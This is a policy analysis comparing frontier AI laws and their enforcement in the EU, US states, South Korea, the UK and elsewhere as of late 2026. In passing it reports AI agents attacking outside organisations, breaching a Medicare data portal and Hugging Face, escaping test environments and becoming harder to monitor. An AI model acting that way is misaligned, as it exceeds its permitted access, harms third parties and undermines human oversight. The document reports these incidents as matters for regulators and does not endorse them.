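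Political favouritism is a related danger. The Pentagon had already cut ties with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Outsiders had little means of checking whether officials acted in good faith. A fair procedure and independent assessors would make abuse harder but not impossible, and a permanent licensing office would have many more chances to favour one company over another.

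Development could also move elsewhere. OpenAI warned in 2024 that S.B. 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Legislators can partly prevent this by applying a law to everyone who sells in their market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. But they can't prevent foreign competitors from catching up while domestic models are under review. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. A six-month review could use up most or all of that lead, but a two-week review would not.

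Blocking a model also creates security risks. Engineers who were using Mythos 5 to repair vulnerabilities lost access on 12 June along with everyone else, while attackers could keep using older models. A licensing law could give defenders early access, as the voluntary federal arrangement does, but officials would then have to decide who qualifies as a defender.

Legislators would also have to decide which activity needs the licence. A licence for release would not cover models that the developer keeps internal. If training needs the licence, officials would have to decide before there is a model to test, based on little more than the planned amount of compute and the developer's record.

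## Judging whether the duties are enforced

A developer that ignores a safety duty faces consequences only if an authority finds out, has the power to act and decides to use it. As of early December 2026, the European Commission appears to be the only authority that has publicly used a law on frontier models to demand answers from developers. California's law has been in force for almost a year without a publicly known penalty, South Korea has put its fines on hold, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer protection law, which long predates their models.

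### The European Commission's powers

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. It has had four main powers over them since 2 August 2026:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Formal requests since 24 August |
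| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | No evaluation announced |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Raised publicly as a possibility in September |
| 101 | Fine a provider | No fine announced |

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets officials start by requesting the records that providers must already keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. A request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers. Officials don't have to show that a provider has broken a rule before they ask.

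If the documents leave doubts, the European Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92*. The procedural rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let evaluators ask for access to the model's weights and the servers that run it, and for the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. Evaluators can have the same access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn the test questions from the logs.

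Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission could fine a provider that refused to do adversarial testing, but Article 93 doesn't list a power to order the tests. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined.

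Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

The July rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests that the provider has broken the Act. This is close to a power to block a release, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous model from a company that had followed every rule. A provider might also challenge the power in court, arguing that legislators never granted it, because neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures.

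Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
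- refuses access for an evaluation

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the violation to impose a fine, but each new investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

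### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

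EU officials asked AI developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

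According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), these requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal talks with the AI Office. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It isn't clear whether the companies had to provide access or had agreed to it.

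On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had attacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November, the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

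Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the matter an investigation and asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. Officials can still ask questions, since Article 91 requires only that they need the answers to assess compliance. A fine would be much harder to defend, because the Commission would have to show that the Act applied to the conduct.

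### Thirty-six evaluators

Stan put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36 in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September *New York Times* article that gives a similar figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit.

Thirty-six people is a small team for this work. If evaluating each model took five people a month, they could test about seven models at a time, with almost nobody left to read incident reports, review frameworks or answer the companies' lawyers. The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use if nobody has time to run the tests. Independent experts can help, but the Commission must first check their ties to the companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months.

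Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, a group of civil society organisations, politicians and researchers pointed out in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The group asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and urged the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

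Companies that build products on someone else's model can report suspected violations through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), so the Commission doesn't have to find every violation itself. These companies may notice errors in the model provider's documentation, but they are unlikely to know about an accident inside its laboratory.

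### The state attorneys general

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. New York's law divides the work similarly. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive the reports too, so prosecutors won't depend on another office to pass them on.

California's fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An explainer from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations. That figure comes from an earlier version of the bill, and legislators later reduced it to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The explainer also describes a power for the attorney general to redefine "large developer", which isn't in the final law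 either.

The penalty section has no rule for counting violations. If a developer failed to send four quarterly summaries in a row, the attorney general would probably claim four violations and up to $4 million. The developer might argue that it had committed one continuing violation. California's maximum penalty is the same for repeat offenders, while the New York text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and the Illinois law both raise their maximum to $3 million.

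The attorneys general can seek a penalty if a large developer doesn't publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The penalty sections don't let them take a model off the market. California's general unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, but it is uncertain whether a judge would use it to halt a model's release.

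### S.B. 53's first year

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any case under S.B. 53 by early December 2026, but there has been at least one public accusation. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

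A court would have to decide how much freedom a developer has to interpret its own promises. Ambiguous wording would protect the developer if the court accepted any reasonable reading, but developers would have to write more carefully if the court read the framework as an ordinary customer would. The attorney general's office declined to comment on whether it was investigating.

The lack of cases is hard to interpret. Companies might be complying, or the attorney general might be unable to tell whether they are. Incident reports are confidential and investigations usually start in private, so there could also be a case the public doesn't know about.

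### South Korea's fine and grace period

South Korea's science ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32, the safety duty for models above the compute threshold, and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The breach itself carries no fine, so a developer could neglect its risk assessments until the ministry noticed, then comply without being fined.

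The ministry also announced that it will not impose fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026, when the Act took effect. During this grace period, it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of people's rights. The ministry wants to give companies time to learn the rules, which is reasonable because it is still writing them. But even after the grace period, the fine would give a large foreign developer little financial reason to comply.

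China's Interim Measures set no fines of their own, but the authorities can suspend a service and apply penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Japan's AI law has no fines, and the United Kingdom has no frontier AI law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US has no federal statute on frontier models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported that month in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had begun that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

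The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, but it isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

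A business practice is deceptive if a company misleads customers about something that affects their decisions. The state laws could make deception cases easier to bring, because they require developers to publish safety promises. If a developer's framework says it tests every model for help with biological weapons, but it skips the test, California could sue the developer for violating its framework, and the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier to show for a promise about their private data than for one about pathogens.

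The FTC can also treat a practice as unfair, even if nobody was misled. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This power could cover an agent that breaks into people's accounts, but it doesn't let the FTC require every developer to run a particular test.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It seeks an order that restricts the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and can pursue large penalties if the company violates the order.

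### The largest fine for a $20 billion developer

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. It earns about $55 million a day, or $634 a second. The table shows the largest fine it could face and how long it would take to earn that amount:

| Law | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
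| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |

California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the EU's maximum. California's fines could still add up if a company missed many reports, but one bad decision about a model might count as only one violation.

The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A well-funded laboratory with a turnover of only €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30 percent of it. The same laboratory would be too small for the three US states' penalties to apply.

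### Do fines of this size change behaviour?

A company that looked only at money would compare its gain from breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose the $20 billion developer could make an extra $200 million by skipping a test it had promised to run and releasing its model a month early. California's $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company, even if it was certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would, but only if the company thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. The actual chance is probably lower, since the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the violation.

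For duties that cost little, a small fine may be enough. A large developer can publish a framework or file a short incident report for much less than $1 million, and most of the duties in the state laws are like this. The main exception is the duty to follow one's own framework, which could mean delaying an important product.

Even a very large fine may not hurt a company much. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC privacy order. This was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, three times the share that the EU AI Act allows. Facebook's share price rose on the day the news came out, partly because investors had expected a penalty of roughly that size.

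Other consequences can cost more than the fine. If a company is worth $500 billion, a 1 percent fall in its share price reduces its value by $5 billion. Business customers may leave a developer that has lied about safety, and people who suffer harm can sue for damages and use a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness. The threat of losing a market could be an even stronger deterrent. If a quarter of the developer's revenue came from the EU, a withdrawal order covering all its models would cost it $5 billion a year, more than eight times the maximum fine.

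This is a good argument against judging a law by its maximum fine alone, but these other consequences also have weaknesses. Customers and investors can't react to an incident that stays confidential. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a company that caused a pandemic couldn't pay for the damage, so the threat of being sued deters companies less than the size of the harm would suggest. The state laws at least allow penalties for a missing report or a false statement before anyone gets hurt.

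A withdrawal order also has to be a believable threat, but it would cut off European companies that use these models every day. According to the *New York Times* article that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders still hadn't decided in late September whether to increase AI regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical harm it might cause if other countries didn't follow.

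## Separating bills from enacted law

Many of the strictest duties discussed in public are still proposals. On 18 November 2026, the office of California's governor published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release with "NEW: Emergency shutdown authority" near the top. State officials do not have this authority. The press release announced a report recommending that legislators create it, and a bill to do so followed almost three weeks later.

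In the US Congress, a proposal often starts as a discussion draft, which legislators publish to collect comments. It has no bill number, and neither chamber can vote on it. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stall. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, as the current one does on 3 January 2027, and members of the next Congress must reintroduce the text if they want to pursue it.

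### Preemption and the December 2025 order

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. Congress can choose how much state law to preempt. For example, if Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audit if the federal rule were a minimum, but not if the rule barred states from requiring more. A preempted state law remains in the state's statutes, but nobody can enforce it unless the preemption ends.

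Only Congress, or an agency using a power that Congress gave it, can preempt state law, so President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws works indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules, and asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

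None of this removed any duty under state law. California's S.B. 53 took effect three weeks later as planned, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. A developer that stopped filing incident reports because of the order would break California law.

The lawsuits could do more, but only if judges accept their arguments. One argument is that a state law places too heavy a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all of the pork came from other states. The Federal Communications Commission's powers cover telephone, broadcasting and similar services, and its authority over safety reports about AI models is doubtful.

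| Federal measure | Main rules on dangerous models | Effect on the California, New York and Illinois laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | None | None directly | Signed |
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Federal rules replace them for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety frameworks, outside assessments, emergency orders | Federal rules probably replace them | In committee |
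| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block a release | Overridden, but how far is unknown | Under negotiation in September; no public text then |
| House proposals of November | Federal rules as a minimum | Stronger state duties survive | Not enacted |

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that she had decided to support a bill because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

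The bipartisan draft's frontier rules resemble the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and the draft uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The penalties are much higher. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a maximum of $1 million per day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that broke the draft's rules for a year could owe $365 million, or 1.8 percent of that revenue.

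In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. A document from Trahan's office describes the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards instead. Roll Call notes that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

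If Congress had passed the draft in March 2027, the preemption would have lasted until March 2030. Illinois therefore couldn't have enforced its yearly audit duty for the first two years after its 2028 start date. Developers would have followed the federal audit rules instead, whether stricter or weaker.

The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labour groups also objected. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*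 (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

In late July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members, three from each party in all, introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill. Its name, FRONTIER, stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing "independent verification organizations", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The largest developers would need continuing assessments from one of these organisations. The assessors would judge whether a framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking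 service BillTrack50. The federal assessment could therefore fail a company for having a weak framework, whereas an Illinois auditor only has to check whether the company followed its framework.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, another tracker, a provisional order could last up to about 45 days and a final one usually up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models had no end date.

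The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention lowering them. If officials can only raise the thresholds, they could exempt developers from the requirements but couldn't extend them to a developer whose smaller model turns out to be dangerous.

The bill's effect on existing state laws is less certain than the draft's. The trackers describe a ban on "new substantive obligations" for developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The three state laws would lose most of their effect if "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones, but would remain in effect if it means duties that states adopt later. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, promises "a uniform national standard", which fits the first reading better. Under either reading, states could still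 protect minors, enforce general consumer law and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

### The Senate draft and its rivals

Senate negotiators were considering a stronger proposal in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The proposal would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

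California and New York mention due care only in their findings. A legal duty of care would let someone argue that a company had been careless even if it had followed its own framework. But courts usually apply such duties after harm occurs, so the power to block a release would matter more for irreversible harm.

Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The bill would also override state laws, but without a text, nobody could tell whether it would override a few duties on frontier developers or nearly every state AI law.

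*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's September proposal to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House proposals of November are more conventional, but they would let states keep stronger laws, while many supporters of a federal law most want it to override state laws.

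Supporters of a ceiling argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty different rules for one model, and that national security is a federal responsibility. The first argument has been weak so far, because the three state laws share most of their wording. It will get stronger if California adopts rules that no other state has. Most leading developers are based there, so its legislators would in effect set national policy.

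Opponents of a federal ceiling on state AI rules worry that it would be updated too slowly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published before the federal drafts came out, argued that copying California's law nationally would freeze it, because Congress rarely updates laws and S.B. 53 gives no agency the power to set standards. The rulemaking powers in the FRONTIER Act partly address this concern. A ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state rules they replaced and officials could tighten them. The public drafts are at least as strict in some areas, such as penalties, but it is not clear that officials could tighten the rules.

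### California's December bills

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, California Governor Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of S.B. 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November report recommended safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, shutdown powers and limits on AI that develops its own successors.

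Two related bills, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, are already law. By mid-September Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. S.B. 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and A.B. 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The governor's office presents mandatory outside oversight as a new recommendation, so neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire an outside assessor or auditor.

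On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced A.B. 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite S.B. 53:

| Subject | S.B. 53, in force | A.B. 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
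| Outside checks | Developer discloses whether it used any | State assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| AI that improves itself | Not a catastrophic risk by itself | Treated as a catastrophic risk |
| Stopping a model | No power | Emergency orders can suspend training, use or release |

Several of these changes would fix known gaps. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue, and evaluators assigned by the state wouldn't depend on the developer to hire them again. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says that it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face met S.B. 53's reporting threshold and that the new definition would cover such incidents.

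The bill would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, the stage at which outsiders know least about it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

Senator Josh Becker's S.B. 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more radical. It would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, reducing risks and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research.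 Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps quarterly.

Counting chips is easier than measuring how dangerous a model is, but a cap on the share of computing power used for research lets a company do more research whenever it buys more chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and may use 40 percent of them for research. If it buys another 100,000 to serve its customers, its research allowance doubles to 80,000 chips, although its models are no safer. Officials could lower the percentage or, on Mowshowitz's reading, limit how fast capabilities advance, but such a limit would again require measuring capabilities. Companies would also argue about which computing counts as research, because a model that answers customers' questions produces data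 that can help train the next one.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, sponsor both bills. The Assembly speaker is a co-author of A.B. 1. Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees welcomed the bills, though one OpenAI employee doubted the proportional caps. Their companies could still lobby against the bills. White also reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, but describes the suit separately from his office's work on S.B. 53.

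A third bill, S.B. 11, would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package that includes a temporary halt to self-improving AI, and S.B. 11 appears to be part of that package.

None of these bills binds anyone yet. Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign them. A bill that becomes law in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house votes to start it sooner. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, which would be before a law on the normal timetable took effect.

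The federal drafts could also block some provisions of the California bills while leaving others in place. A limit on research computing regulates model development, so the June draft would block it. An order to stop releasing a model arguably regulates deployment, which that draft leaves to the states.

### How duties weaken before signature

An introduced bill is also a poor guide to the law that may follow. S.B. 1047's successor, S.B. 53, first passed California's Senate by 37 votes to 0, but that version was mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Legislators later added an audit requirement and removed it before the bill reached the governor, so the unanimous vote did not show support for audits.

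New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause before signature, but its ban on unreasonably risky releases remained until the law was rewritten in March 2026. A duty can therefore weaken after signature if the governor and legislators have agreed to amend the law before it takes effect.

Illinois kept its audit requirement, which may have been easier to accept because the auditors' role was limited and the audits were delayed until 2028. This one case shows that industry opposition doesn't always remove an audit requirement.

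The evaluators and emergency orders in A.B. 1 resemble provisions that legislators removed from earlier bills, so legislators may remove them too. But the politics have changed since 2024. The attorney general and the Assembly's speaker now support such powers, and the governor who vetoed S.B. 1047 has recommended some of them.

### Britain's promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government hadn't introduced a bill by early December 2026, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. Prime Minister Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported that month in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. If ministers wait for the G20 summit in November 2027, a British law is unlikely before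 2028.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave another reason for caution in December, arguing that British testing rules could cause the country to lose access to foreign models. Britain relies heavily on American AI and makes up only about 3 percent of the world economy, so a developer that faced a long compulsory test there might launch late or not launch there at all. In 2024, Apple delayed its new AI features in the EU and Meta withheld some models there, and both blamed European regulation.

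But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in the EU, where testing is compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic already give Britain's AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily. A law that required what they do now, with a short deadline and no power to delay a release, would give them little reason to leave. Reynolds's argument is much stronger against a law that made companies wait for approval.

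A country can lose access to AI models even if it avoids regulating them. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, British users also lost access to them, although Britain had no testing law.

### Australia and other countries

In 2024 Australia's government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. An OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal led the government to change course, and by November 2026 it was planning tougher rules. To deal with a similar breach, a law would need to make foreign developers tell the Australian government about unauthorised access by their agents, with a deadline that runs from when they first suspect a problem.

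Brazil's PL 2338/2023 passed the Senate in December 2024 but still needs approval from the Chamber of Deputies. It mostly regulates AI by the risk of its uses and adds duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. This makes it closer to the EU's approach than most bills outside Europe. The Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian bills, none of which is law, also sort AI systems broadly by risk. They would affect a bank that screens loan applicants more than a frontier model developer.

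## Comparing stated concern with legal duty across jurisdictions

The table shows the legal force behind each jurisdiction's answers to the six questions as of early December 2026. "Binding" means that an enacted law creates the duty or power, even if it has not yet taken effect. "Voluntary" covers codes, agreements, strategies and political statements, and "proposed" means that only a bill exists. The marks cover only dangerous capabilities, so a binding rule about something else, such as political content, counts as absent.

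| Jurisdiction | Danger named | Models covered | Testing | Incident reporting | Power to block | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Voluntary (in the Code) | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| California | Binding | Binding | Binding (assessment only) | Binding | Proposed | Binding |
| New York, from 2027 | Binding | Binding | Binding (assessment only) | Binding | Absent | Binding |
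| Illinois, from 2027 | Binding | Binding | Binding (assessment only) | Binding | Absent | Binding |
| South Korea | Absent | Binding | Binding (assessment only) | Absent | Absent | Binding (fines on hold) |
| China | Voluntary | Absent | Absent (content only) | Absent (content only) | Binding (public services) | Absent (content only) |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Proposed | Binding (export law) | Binding (export and consumer law) |
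| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary (procedures only) | Absent | Absent |
| Japan | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary (government suppliers) | Absent | Absent (public naming only) |

Other countries would add few binding marks, since most rely on voluntary arrangements or on bills that haven't passed.

### Four cells that are hard to mark

The first column lists the EU as "voluntary", even though it has the strictest law, because the specific dangers are named only in a recital and the voluntary Code, not in the articles. A lawyer could still argue for "binding", since a court would probably use the recital to decide what Article 55 covers.

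The table's testing entries for South Korea and the three US states depend on whether an assessment done on paper counts as a test.

In China, chatbots have to pass a content test before launch, and the Interim Measures require providers to report illegal content to the authorities. Neither rule involves measuring dangerous capabilities, so the table doesn't count them or mark China's testing as "binding". Counting them would make China look about as strict as the EU. The table does count the power to block a service, because officials worried about a capability could in practice refuse to accept the service's filing.

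The dispute over Fable 5 showed that the US federal government has the power to block a model. But it has no procedure for dangerous models, though the word "binding" may suggest one.

### How Schwab and colleagues built their dataset

The main systematic study is the August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which it calls "AI middle-powers". They include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, as well as countries rarely included in these comparisons, such as Kenya, Peru and Nigeria.

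The researchers searched official sources up to 30 July 2026 for documents that either defined general-purpose AI or responded to risks specific to it. They then checked each document for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. They made one record for each relevant section. If a completed search found nothing in one of these four areas, they recorded the absence too, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had checked.

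The coding recorded a document's legal form separately from the force of its wording. A guideline stating that companies "must" test a model has strong wording but a weak legal form, and many documents had this combination. Of the 94 provisions worded as requirements, most were outside binding law.

The result was 382 provisions from 101 documents, plus 205 recorded absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none.

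### What the provisions require

Governments often write about evaluation, but only six of the 136 provisions the researchers found on it are binding. Two of the six assign work to public bodies and place no duty on developers. One has the European Commission assess certain AI systems itself, and the other requires Brazilian courts to audit their impact assessments. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require organisations to evaluate themselves. Human uplift studies appear only twice, in the EU's Code and in a British document about the AI Security Institute's methods.

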